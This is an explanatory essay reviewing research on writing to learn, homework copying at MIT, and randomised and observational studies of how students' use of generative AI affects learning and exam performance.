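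The test of inferences is fairer than the poll-tax question, which assumes that politics was the main cause of Ireland's losses. A student who had weighed the sources and decided that the blight mattered more would see little resemblance to a poll tax, and would get a low score for a defensible view.

Connecting more facts doesn't guarantee a better conclusion. *Reading and Writing Activities that Promote Understanding* (2019), a summary for teachers of related work by Voss and Wiley, includes extracts from two students' essays. One student, writing an argument, connected the famine, the loss of voting rights and emigration, and concluded that the population fell because people "were being persecuted for their beliefs" or had little say in government. The other, writing a narrative, mentioned bad harvests and taxes on crops. The argument is more ambitious, but its conclusion is historically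 doubtful, since most of the people who died were killed by hunger and disease.

In two follow-up experiments, on the Irish famine and on the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens, Wiley again found that undergraduates who wrote arguments did better on inferences and analogies, though each group had only five to ten students. She also tracked the eye movements of four students as they read about the famine. All four read the documents once, in order. The two who were going to write narratives then said they were ready to start. The two who were going to write arguments went back to the sources and reread the sentences that mattered most for working out causes. One of them called up documents in pairs and read back and forth between them. Four students are very little evidence, but if others behave the same way, students learn part of what they gain from writing an argument before they start writing,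 by rereading the sources with a question in mind.

### When a summary teaches more

In *Summary versus argument tasks when working with multiple documents* (Gil, Bråten and colleagues, 2010), undergraduates read five documents about climate change in order to write either a summary or an argument. The students who were going to summarise understood and combined the documents better, although the researchers had also expected arguments to have the advantage. Gil Pelluch's doctoral thesis, *Effects of personal epistemology beliefs, task conditions and prior knowledge*, reports a similar result, again contrary to the predictions.

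A second experiment by Gil and colleagues helps explain this. Students who already knew a lot about the topic benefited from working towards an argument, while those who knew little seemed to do worse. This may be because beginners have to decide who is right while they are still working out what the documents say.

Wiley and colleagues reviewed this research almost twenty years after the Irish famine experiments and concluded that the wording of the task also matters. Gil's students were told to "express and justify your personal opinion", which a student can do without using the sources much. In one experiment in the review, high-school students wrote about the Gulf of Tonkin incident, the 1964 naval clash that drew the United States further into the Vietnam War. Students who gave their opinions strayed from the documents and made generalisations and moral judgements that they didn't back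 up. Students who wrote descriptions stayed close to the documents, but relied mostly on a single one. In another experiment, students wrote better essays about the Panamanian revolution of 1903 when asked what factors contributed to it than when asked how far Theodore Roosevelt's government was responsible.

This counts against one explanation of the original result. According to Eldridge, Wiley and Voss had suggested that arguments might work partly because they are more personal. They also suggested that people who argue have to justify their claims with evidence, and the later experiments fit that explanation better. Still, asking for an opinion isn't always harmful. In a German study of a medical controversy, students who first compared the different authors' positions and then justified their own view covered the controversy more evenly than students who wrote summaries. Perhaps it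 is safe to ask students for their opinions once they have had to set out the other positions.

*The effects of argumentation goals on recall, causal understanding and reasoning* (Mao, 2009), a master's thesis, points to a different benefit. Preparing to write an argument made students better at arguing about a text without improving their knowledge of what it said. Mao randomly assigned 120 university students to study a web text in preparation for writing an argument, writing a summary or taking a recall test. The three groups did about equally well on recall and on questions about causes. But when everyone wrote an essay evaluating the theories in the text, the students who had prepared to argue gave more reasons, and more of their reasons were sound. These students took the tests without having written their arguments, so writing them might have had further benefits.

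Wiley and colleagues concluded that students seem to learn most when they have to "construct and justify what they think is the best explanation" of an event or phenomenon. But students can learn less from argument tasks than from descriptive ones if the question invites opinions, or if they are young, read poorly, know little about the topic or expect to find one right answer in the texts.

### From school to university

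Graham and colleagues studied only schoolchildren, but 21 of the 48 studies that Bangert-Drowns and colleagues pooled took place in colleges. When recalculated in metafor, the college effects averaged 0.24 SD, close to the results for primary and high schools. But the effects varied a lot, and a new college programme could plausibly have an effect anywhere from −0.23 to 0.73 SD. Some of the gain may not be learning, because the outcomes included final grades (Viechtbauer, *Studies on the Effectiveness of Writing-to-Learn Interventions*), which can include marks for the writing itself.

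Better evidence from universities is on its way. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Meta-analysis of College Writing Interventions on Writing and Learning Outcomes* (2024) describes a project, funded until June 2027, whose organisers expect to pool 200 to 300 studies and plan to analyse writing skill and learning of course content separately. Separating the results by type of writing task would also help. Arnold, Umanath and colleagues, in *Understanding the cognitive processes involved in writing to learn*, attribute the mixed results so far to researchers' habit of grouping summaries, term papers and many other tasks together.

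The experiments with undergraduates used tasks unlike most coursework. In Wiley's famine experiment, students read ten short pages that she had chosen. A student writing a term paper finds her own sources and may work for weeks. The closest comparison is in *Two routes to the same place* (Arnold, Eliseev and colleagues, 2021), in which students wrote some essays from memory and others with the text in front of them. The essays from memory were shorter, quicker to write and lower in quality, but students learned just as much from them. The students believed they had learned more from the open-book essays, the kind that universities usually set as coursework.

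A long essay is an inefficient way to learn the facts of a subject. The better argument for essays is that a student who writes thirty of them over a degree should become good at handling evidence and making a case. Experiments that last a session or two and then test knowledge of the topic can't measure this. Some school programmes have run for months, and in several that Wiley and colleagues describe, pupils later argued better or learned more from new sources. But those pupils also had lessons in how to judge evidence and build an argument, so it's hard to say how much the writing contributed.

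### What could a student hand over?

A student can leave spelling correction and reference formatting to someone else and lose almost no learning, unless the course is meant to teach those skills. The same is probably true of grammar correction for a student writing in a second language, as long as the corrections don't change her meaning.

Finding sources is also fairly safe to hand over. Wiley and colleagues cite research in which students given a set of documents spent more time making sense of them than students who had to search the internet. Students who worked only from reliable documents also wrote more accurate essays than those whose set included unreliable ones. But students who never evaluate sources won't learn how to do it. In one experiment, undergraduates who had practised judging sources about diets learned more from their next set, about volcanoes, and included fewer false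 causes in their essays.

Someone else can raise objections to a student's argument, and this may help, since people are poor at spotting flaws in their own arguments. But she needs to answer the objections herself, because that is when she finds out whether her claim holds up.

Summarising the reading may be the most valuable part of the work for a beginner, even though it looks harmless to delegate. In Gil's second experiment, the students who knew least seemed to be better off summarising than arguing. A beginner who gets ready-made summaries of five articles and writes her own argument from them misses the step that would have prepared her to argue, which she may not be ready to do. Someone who knows the field well loses much less by skipping the summaries.

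If Klein and Samuels are right about where the learning happens, students should lose the most learning by handing over the work of relating the sources and choosing a position. The effect of handing over the drafting is harder to judge. Even after settling their claim, their evidence and the order of their points, many writers discover that the evidence doesn't support the claim only when they try to write the sentence that joins the two. None of these experiments removed only the drafting, though some of those on writing with AI come close.

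## What happens to students who skip the practice?

Nobody seems to have tested what students who bought essays knew afterwards. A researcher would have to match each buyer to later exam results, which anonymous surveys don't allow. Universities could do it only for the few students they catch, who may be more careless than other buyers and may leave before they sit another exam. Essay mills have customer lists but no reason to share them.

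The closest evidence comes from online homework, where a computer records who answered each problem and how long it took. At MIT, physics students who copied most of their homework ended the term far behind on the kinds of problem they had copied. Two large studies from 2026 found similar losses where students could use AI. These results support the prediction that students who outsource their work do worse unaided. But nobody assigned these students to outsource, so something else about them or their circumstances may explain part of the loss.

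### Copying physics homework at MIT

In *Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying*, Palazzo, Lee and colleagues (2010) used data from four terms of introductory physics, which every MIT undergraduate had to take. Students did their weekly homework on MasteringPhysics, an online tutor that set problems and offered hints.

The researchers discovered the copying by accident while studying how students learn online. They measured the time between a student opening a problem and submitting the right answer. According to Science News' *Homework makes the grade* (2010), the times clustered around one minute, ten minutes, and a day or two. The one-minute answers came faster than a student could read the question. The online tutor also showed problems one at a time, so students could not easily work out all the answers first and then enter them together. David Pritchard, the physicist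 who led the group, recalled thinking at first that MIT must have some geniuses, but the researchers concluded that these students already had the answers from someone else.

In his master's thesis, *Detection, patterns, consequences, and remediation of electronic homework copying* (2006), Palazzo describes an algorithm that used times, wrong answers and requests for hints to estimate the probability that each completed problem was copied. It must have made some mistakes, since a student who saw a problem on a friend's screen and solved it on paper would look like a copier, while one who copied slowly would not. These errors would probably make copiers and non-copiers look more alike than they were. The algorithm still detected about 50% more copying than students admitted in an anonymous survey.

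The Tech's *MasteringPhysics copiers are more likely to fail 8.01T* (2010) reports that in autumn 2003, 51% of students copied less than a tenth of their problems and 10% copied more than half. These heavy copiers scored 1.3 standard deviations lower on the final exam than the students who copied least.

Palazzo and colleagues report a larger headline figure, linking copying to a decline of 2 SD over the term, relative to other students, on exam problems similar to the homework. They extrapolated that figure to a student who copied every problem; the heavy copiers copied 62% on average. Students who copied more than 30% of their problems were also about three times as likely to fail the course.

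The copiers did about as well as everyone else on a test on the first day of class, and other measures of students' initial ability in maths and physics had little or no connection with copying.

### Did the copying cause the decline?

Copying was linked to the decline on problems that needed an algebraic answer, but not significantly to how much students learned about physics concepts, measured by tests before and after the course. Students who copy may also study less in general, which alone could lower their marks. But Young-Jin Lee, one of the researchers, argues in MIT News' *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds* that copying probably caused their decline on the topics they copied, since they did learn the others.

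This makes general laziness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Students may learn concepts in class but need practice at home to become good at algebraic problems. If so, students who did little work outside class would fall behind mainly on the algebra, whether they copied the homework or left it blank, because they would miss the practice either way.

Some students may also have copied because they had already fallen behind. The rate of copying was three times higher after the midterm exams than in the first three weeks. Palazzo attributed this to students needing about three weeks to find people to copy from. But a student who lost track of the course in week five would also have started copying around then, and would have done badly in the final anyway. The researchers blamed time pressure for the copying. Two nights before a deadline, students who copied little had finished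 about half of the assignment, while those who copied a lot had finished about 15%.

Copying later fell from about 11% of online problems to under 3%. The biggest drop came when MIT replaced lectures in the mechanics course with a more interactive format that had fewer than 20 students per member of staff. The rate halved again in the electricity and magnetism course, after changes to the software made copying harder and letter grades replaced a simple pass. The failure rate fell too, but this is weak evidence that copying makes students fail, because students who get more help from their teachers should fail less often even if they copy as much as before.

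### Problems that fit into a chatbot

Students who get answers from AI no longer need three weeks to find someone to copy from. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* looks for signs of this AI use in ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. The records don't show who used AI, so the paper compares word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem is harder to hand over because she has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

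Comparing the two types of problem helps because many other changes should affect both. If students became less patient, or the platform became easier to use, they would probably speed up on graph problems as well as word problems. A speed-up that appears after ChatGPT's release, and only on the problems that are easy to enter into a chatbot, suggests that AI is the cause.

Such a gap did open in the eleven quarters after the release. Across 3.2 million records, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school. Ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use a chatbot while they work, showed no detectable change.

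Students are unlikely to have saved that time by learning faster, perhaps with AI explaining the problems. The evidence is a separate set of 12.2 million response times from a test that American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision and others alone. The time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graphs when students were unsupervised, but didn't change when they were supervised. If students had become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker in both settings.

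The researchers then looked at whether students still knew the material. The test normally picks each question based on the student's performance, which would distort a comparison over time, so they used only the one question in thirty that the software assigns regardless of performance. In 6,698 supervised answers, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so if 60% of students used to get a problem right, a 25% fall in the odds would mean that about 53% now do.

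This estimate is much less precise than the ones for time. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds, so the loss could be trivial or very large.

On unsupervised tests, the odds of a right answer rose by 85%. The researchers argue that only AI could plausibly lower supervised scores and raise unsupervised ones. That is too strong, because the two changes may have different causes. Unsupervised scores almost certainly rose because students used AI during the test. Supervised scores could have fallen because something else, such as weaker reading after the pandemic, made word problems harder for recent students. AI use during practice is a good explanation for the fall, but the rise on unsupervised tests doesn't prove it.

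The link between practising less and knowing less is also indirect. The practice times and test answers came from different groups of students, so we can't tell whether a student who rushed her homework then failed the test. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. AI agents that can control a browser are making graph problems easier to hand over too, so this comparison will become less useful.

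### Before and after a student starts using AI

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) tracks individual students through 30 months of school records, covering 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey. The schools' software recorded when each student opened and submitted weekend homework, and the students took closed-book exams in all their subjects every month.

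After six months of using AI, students spent about 45 minutes on a homework assignment instead of 64. Their homework scores rose, but their exam scores fell. The table gives the changes as a percentage of the average score before AI, so a 20% fall would take an average student from 70 marks to 56.

| Outcome | Change | Effect size | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | +18% | +1.9 SD | 6–10 months |
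| Monthly exams, all subjects | −20% | −1.4 SD | 6–10 months |
| Monthly exams, mathematics only | −22% | −0.84 SD | 6–10 months |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | −1.5 SD | 2 years or more |
| College entrance exam | −18% | −1.3 SD | 2 years or more |

In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls a fall of 1.4 standard deviations (SD) extraordinarily large for education research. The figure is so large partly because it is based on averages over seven to nine subjects. A student's good and bad subjects partly cancel out, so these averages differ less between students than marks in one subject do. This makes the SD smaller, so the same fall in marks equals more SDs. The 0.84 SD fall in mathematics is better for comparison with other research, and it is still very large.

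To isolate the effect of AI, Strömberg and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (users' score after − users' score before) − (non-users' score after − non-users' score before)

Suppose the AI users' average falls from 100 to 82 over six months, while the average of students who never used AI rises from 100 to 102. The users lost 18 points, but without AI they would presumably have gained 2 like everyone else, so the estimated effect is −20 points. The researchers made this comparison separately for each group of students who started in the same month, then averaged the results.

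The method allows for users being better or worse students to begin with, but it assumes that without AI, both groups' scores would have changed in the same way. Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that the estimates depend on such assumptions. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, but the earlier scores are reassuring. In the ten months before students started using AI, future users and non-users had almost identical averages, which moved together, so the users were not already falling behind when they turned to AI.

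Another possibility is that something else went wrong around the time students started using AI. Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents move away for work. She might start using AI because nobody is there to help, and her marks might fall because her parents have gone. Strömberg and colleagues reply that scores almost never fall this much for other reasons. Among students who weren't using AI, only five saw their scores fall by more than 20% over six months. Most students hadn't started using AI in 2022 and 2023, so if family crises often did this much damage, more cases should have appeared among them. This is a good argument against crises explaining the whole effect, though smaller troubles could still explain some of it.

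The starting dates are less worrying, even though they rely on students' memories. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered for their AI apps, but nobody checked. If students had reported dates that were too late, their scores would have started falling before those dates, and they didn't. Dates that were too early would make the decline look slower than it was, without changing its eventual size.

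The size of the effect is harder to accept than its direction. Students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, only 5% to 6% of their study time, yet their exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that solving problems teaches more per hour than other kinds of study, and that students who outsourced their weekend homework probably outsourced other schoolwork too. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't measure either.

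The entrance-exam results are weaker evidence than the monthly ones. Students sit each of these exams once, so the researchers couldn't check whether users' and non-users' scores had been moving together before the users started using AI. The losses in the table also apply only to students who had started by the middle of 2023, when AI use was still rare, and they may have been unusual. Across all users, including recent ones, the average loss was about 7%. The larger losses among early users still make sense, because an entrance exam covers several years of material and recent users had learned most of it without AI.

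Students who used AI more also lost more on monthly exams, from 5% for those who reported using it for up to an hour a week to 30% for those who reported five hours or more. The average loss was 27% in the social sciences, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. As at MIT, the harm was not confined to students who were already struggling. The best third lost 24%, compared with 16% for the weakest third, perhaps partly because good students have more to lose if they stop practising.

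The loss has been shrinking. Students who had been using AI for five months scored about 25% lower in early 2023 but 16% lower in June 2025. The loss also shrank within a fixed group of early users, so a change in who was using AI doesn't fully explain the trend. Students or teachers may have been adapting.

### Students who used AI and kept up their hours

Most of the users seem to have had AI do their homework. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than any non-user. Their homework scores were about what a chatbot would get, and their exam scores were very low.

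Some users still spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment, as non-users did. They got higher homework scores than non-users, which suggests that they were using AI for it, and about the same exam scores. Their exam scores before AI had been about average, so they don't seem to have been unusually able. These results could mean that AI does no harm as long as students put in the time.

But few students kept spending a long time on homework. Benjamin Riley, a critic of AI in education, asked Strömberg how many users had spent at least 75 minutes on theirs, and reports in *The 50 Percent Problem* that only 20 had, each in a single month. After more than five months of AI use, only four students ever spent more than 65 minutes. Riley also points out that even the users who spent as much time as non-users learned no more than the non-users did.

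These students also chose how long to work, just as the MIT students chose whether to copy. Strömberg and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that longer homework would restore what the others had lost. If some students kept up their hours because their parents were watching, closer supervision might help others too. But if they had worked out how to learn with a chatbot, requiring their classmates to spend an hour with one might achieve very little.

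## Do students learn less when they work with AI?

Students learn less when AI does the practice they need, and may learn slightly more when it explains things while they work. Researchers have run more than twenty randomised experiments on this. In one of the experiments closest to ordinary coursework, undergraduates who could use ChatGPT while writing an essay did slightly better on later tests than those who couldn't. In other experiments, access to AI led pupils practising maths and programmers learning a new tool to do worse on later tests.

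The main doubt about the homework studies is that students chose whether to copy or use AI. Random assignment removes that doubt. But many of the randomized experiments lasted less than an hour, and participants had little else to do. They are better evidence of how much students learn from an hour with AI than of whether students who have AI at home still spend that hour working.

### An essay with and without ChatGPT

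Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College without mentioning AI. Each student got one of three technical topics that most knew little about: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. They had up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay of about 500 words. One question was which of three barriers to carbon capture was the most critical to overcome, and why.

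All the students received a short introductory text and could search the web. Half could also use ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which was already open on their computers. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a five-question test without any help. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote a second essay on a different question about the same topic, again without help. Nobody had told them to expect more tests, and only 5% had looked anything up in the meantime.

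On the first test, students without AI got 56.3% of the answers right, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 SD. A week later, students without AI got 50.0% right on a longer test, and earlier access to AI added 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. The effect in SD fell proportionally less than the effect in points because scores on the second test were less spread out. On both tests, AI raised the average score by less than half a question.

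The first essays are a poor measure of learning because ChatGPT wrote some of them. A detector flagged 22 percentage points more of the text as AI-generated in the AI group than in the other group. The second essays are a better measure. An AI model and graders who didn't know which group each student was in marked these essays, and students who had earlier had access to AI scored 0.24 SD higher. The clearest improvement, 0.35 SD, was in their use of evidence and examples.

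The gains a week later are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals running from about zero to 0.44 SD for the test and from about zero to about 0.5 SD for the essay. Cheating may explain part of the gain on the first test. Students in the AI group were about 10 percentage points more likely to admit later that they had used forbidden help on it, and excluding everyone who admitted this cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Neither staff nor students reported any cheating on the second test.

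However, a third of the AI group never used the ChatGPT account, which lowers the averages. For students who used it because they were allowed to, Contractor and Reyes estimate gains of 0.41 SD at first and 0.30 SD a week later.

Both groups worked for about the same time, but students with AI spent 48% of it writing, compared with 53% for students without AI, and spent the difference reading and searching. Research on writing to learn might suggest that they would remember more facts and argue less well. Their second essays showed no sign of this, though the difference in writing time was less than two minutes out of 35.

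A widely cited experiment on essays is much weaker evidence, though its results sound more alarming. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays, a third with ChatGPT, a third with Google Search and a third with neither. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. They also remained less engaged when they later wrote without ChatGPT, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in that session.

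Unsurprisingly, people's brains are less active while ChatGPT writes part of their essay, but brain activity is not a measure of learning. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, point out that Kosmyna and colleagues never tested how well the participants could write without AI. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the study, also criticise its small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. The poor recall is the most relevant finding here. It suggests that people don't remember sentences they didn't write, which would be equally true of a bought essay.

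### When AI does the practice

In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students could learn from what ChatGPT told them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested the use of AI in school maths, where pupils learn largely by solving problems themselves. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with a chatbot running GPT-4, some with a tutor version of it and some without AI. Then they all took an exam without help.

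Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% lower on the exam, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Because the average was only roughly 31 marks out of 100, the 17% drop was about 5 marks, or −0.19 SD by Contractor and Reyes's conversion. In the summary of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the earlier version of their paper, Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice.

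The tutor ran on the same model with different instructions. It gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers, so a pupil stuck on an equation could get help with the next step but still had to solve it. Pupils who used the tutor solved 127% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored about the same on the exam (a difference of −0.01 SD). The tutor therefore prevented nearly all of the loss but produced no exam gain, so practice scores alone would have made it look far more effective than it was.

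Working with AI can hurt people's unassisted performance within 15 minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 problems on fractions. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the group without AI solved 74% and skipped 11%.

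The first comparison was biased against the AI group. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass that check by copying from GPT-5. In the second experiment, they excluded such people with a test given before the AI was available. The gap shrank, with the AI group getting 71% right and the others 77% (−0.20 SD), and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension questions, the AI group got 76% right and the others 89% (−0.42 SD). The AI group skipped 8% of the questions and the others 1%.

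Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence. They suggest that people who have just received instant answers find ordinary effort harder to bear and never discover what they could have done alone. That may be right, but participants were paid the same regardless of how well they did, and some may simply have been annoyed at losing a tool that had been doing the work. The test came immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day. Trattner cautions that these results, like those on maths and programming, don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

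*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a larger loss among programmers. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio, a Python library they hadn't used before. Half could use an assistant running GPT-4o that would write the complete code on request. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group scored 17% lower, which Shen and Tamkin equate to two grade points (−0.74 SD). The size of the loss is uncertain because the sample was small. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the other developers learned by running into errors and fixing them, which the AI group mostly avoided.

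### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

In most of these experiments, people with AI chose how to use it. At Middlebury, a research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted students by whether the AI had done the work for them (automation), worked with them (augmentation) or both (mixed). The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and all the students who had no access to AI.

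| Outcome | Automation (7 students) | Mixed (20 students) | Augmentation (46 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay, with AI | +1.50 | +0.89 | +0.09 |
| First test, unaided | +0.29 | +0.58 | +0.34 |
| Test a week later, unaided | −0.24 | +0.28 | +0.24 |
| Essay a week later, unaided | −0.14 | +0.25 | +0.23 |

Automation users handed in by far the best first essays but showed no benefit on a test a week later. Research on contract cheating would predict this result, but the group had only seven students. The confidence interval for their later test runs from about −1.0 to +0.5 SD, so the true effect could be a large loss or a sizeable gain. An AI model that sorted the same conversations put 18 students in the automation group, so the group's size depends heavily on how automation is defined. The seven also knew more about their topics beforehand, with 43% right on the opening test compared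 with 27% for augmentation users.

The detector flagged 57% of the text in the mixed users' first essays as AI-generated, yet their later results were about as good as those of students who mainly asked for explanations. Having AI write much of a draft may do little harm to students who also use it to understand the topic, but again there were too few students to be sure.

Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern among developers. Those who had the assistant write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Those who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%, and took about five minutes longer. Developers who kept asking the assistant to find and fix their errors did worst, averaging 24%. They were also the slowest, so working longer with AI doesn't guarantee learning more. Shen and Tamkin divided only about 26 people among six ways of using the assistant,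 so one person could shift any of these averages considerably.

In Liu's second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used GPT-5 to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The people who asked for hints may already have been better at fractions or keener, so the gap doesn't show that asking for hints protects learning. The 37 people in the AI group who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had access. Since neither used the AI, the 37 were probably better at fractions to begin with, even though a short opening test had found no significant difference between the groups.

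Better evidence comes from experiments that steer randomly chosen learners towards one way of using AI. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them the steered learners did better on later tests than learners who used the same AI freely. The gains were 0.18 SD for Bastani's tutor over the ordinary chatbot, 0.22 SD for written guidance (Gallegos), about 0.13 SD for having pupils take notes while they used AI (Kreijkes and colleagues), and 0.78 SD for giving engineering students a structured series of prompts (Hou and colleagues). The last study had only 95 participants.

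In the other two experiments, steering made no difference to what students learned. Franco and colleagues gave some students at the University of Nottingham advice on how to learn Esperanto with ChatGPT. The students pasted fewer questions into it but did no better on the exam. Bassner and colleagues found that programming students learned no more from a tutor that guided them step by step than from ordinary ChatGPT. So steering probably helps, but less than the differences between self-chosen groups suggest.

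Making students work alone before they use AI doesn't always help. Fischer and colleagues gave economics students in Berlin an AI tutor to use with two textbook excerpts. Students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 SD higher on the exam than students with only the textbook. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes first scored 0.13 SD higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

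An AI tutor can also increase learning. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which physics undergraduates learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class. The tutor had structured lessons and teaching methods built in, so it was closer to a short course than to a chatbot.

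Students sometimes misjudge how much AI helps them. Bastani's pupils overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. At Middlebury, students without AI guessed that it would have raised their later scores by 25.5 percentage points. Students who had had access guessed 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9. Some experience with AI followed by a test may correct overconfidence, though students rarely get to test themselves with and without AI.

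### Learning from a finished example

Lira and colleagues found that people can learn more from AI while doing less work. They taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as keeping it short and making it easy to read. One group then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter on their own. A second practised with an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the principles, and a third didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

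People who practised with AI typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone and spent slightly less time, 3.7 minutes instead of 4.2. Yet their new letters were better by 0.38 SD, and by 0.41 SD when they wrote another a day later. Most people asked to predict the result had expected the opposite. In a further experiment, people who looked at a letter the AI had revised, without practising, improved as much as those who practised with the tool, which suggests that people learned from seeing a good example.

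The scoring favoured the AI because raters judged the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied. The advantage was smaller when other people chose which letter writers they would rather interview. They chose writers from the AI group 54% of the time and writers who had practised alone 50% of the time. In another experiment, people who practised with AI scored 0.20 SD higher on the five principles than people who received feedback from professional editors, but were no more likely to get the imaginary interview.

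A cover letter is also unusually easy to learn by example, because good letters look much alike. A student can learn how to organise an argument from a good essay on the Irish famine, but not what to conclude about carbon capture. Contractor and Reyes mention a study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better without help after they had worked with an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers didn't. Perhaps the senior lawyers could see what made the drafts good. Lira and colleagues found no such difference between strong and weak writers, but they had just taught all the writers what to look for.

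### Time spent and learning per hour

AI can change how long students work, and it can change how much they learn from each hour of work. Roughly:

learning from an assignment = hours spent × learning per hour

Suppose a student would normally spend three hours on an essay. AI explains the difficult parts, so she learns 20% more per hour, but it also lets her finish in two hours. She gets 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 hours' worth of normal learning instead of 3, so she learns 20% less in total despite learning more per hour.

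Contractor and Reyes wanted to measure only learning per hour, so they gave both groups the same 35-minute limit. Students could stop sooner, but they couldn't leave until 50 minutes after the session began, so they had little reason to hurry. Both groups used nearly all of the time, but students working at home have more reason to finish early because they can then do something else.

From their results, we can roughly estimate how much time a student could save with AI before she learned less than she would without it. Without AI, the 35 minutes raised test scores by 1.02 SD over the opening test. With AI, the gain was 0.28 SD larger, so students learned about 28% more in the same time. If learning is proportional to time, that advantage disappears once a student cuts her time by about 22%, from 35 minutes to 27. The cuts in the observational studies were larger, at about 27% for college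 students' word problems in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* and about 30% for the Chinese pupils' homework.

By this arithmetic, a student who cut her time that much would learn 7% to 10% less than without AI. The loss could be smaller, because the last ten minutes of work may teach less than the first ten. It could also be larger, because the 28% comes from the immediate test, on which some of the AI group cheated, and from a setting in which few students simply had ChatGPT write the essay.

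Contractor and Reyes therefore don't claim that widespread use of AI will increase learning. Their results are compatible with the Chinese pupils' large losses in exam scores.

AI seems to have lowered learning per hour in two of the studies, so differences in time don't fully explain the results. In Bastani's study, lessons had a fixed length, and pupils with the ordinary chatbot still learned less. The developers who used AI took about as long as those who didn't, and they also learned less.

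### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the main experiments. Each effect is the difference in unaided performance between people who had worked with AI and people who had done the same task without it.

| Experiment | Task | Time | AI help | Delay before test | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Study a topic and write an essay | Up to 35 minutes | ChatGPT (GPT-4o), used freely | None / one week | +0.28 / +0.21 |
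| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot | School maths | Four 90-minute sessions | GPT-4, used freely | Tested after practice | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | School maths | Four 90-minute sessions | GPT-4, hints without answers | Tested after practice | −0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | About 15 minutes | GPT-5, with solutions loaded | None | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Reading comprehension | About 13 minutes | GPT-5, used freely | None | −0.42 |
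| Shen and Tamkin | Programming with a new library | Up to 35 minutes | GPT-4o, could write all the code | None | −0.74 |
| Lira and colleagues | Rewriting a cover letter | About 4 minutes | Custom tool that rewrote the letter | None / one day | +0.38 / +0.41 |

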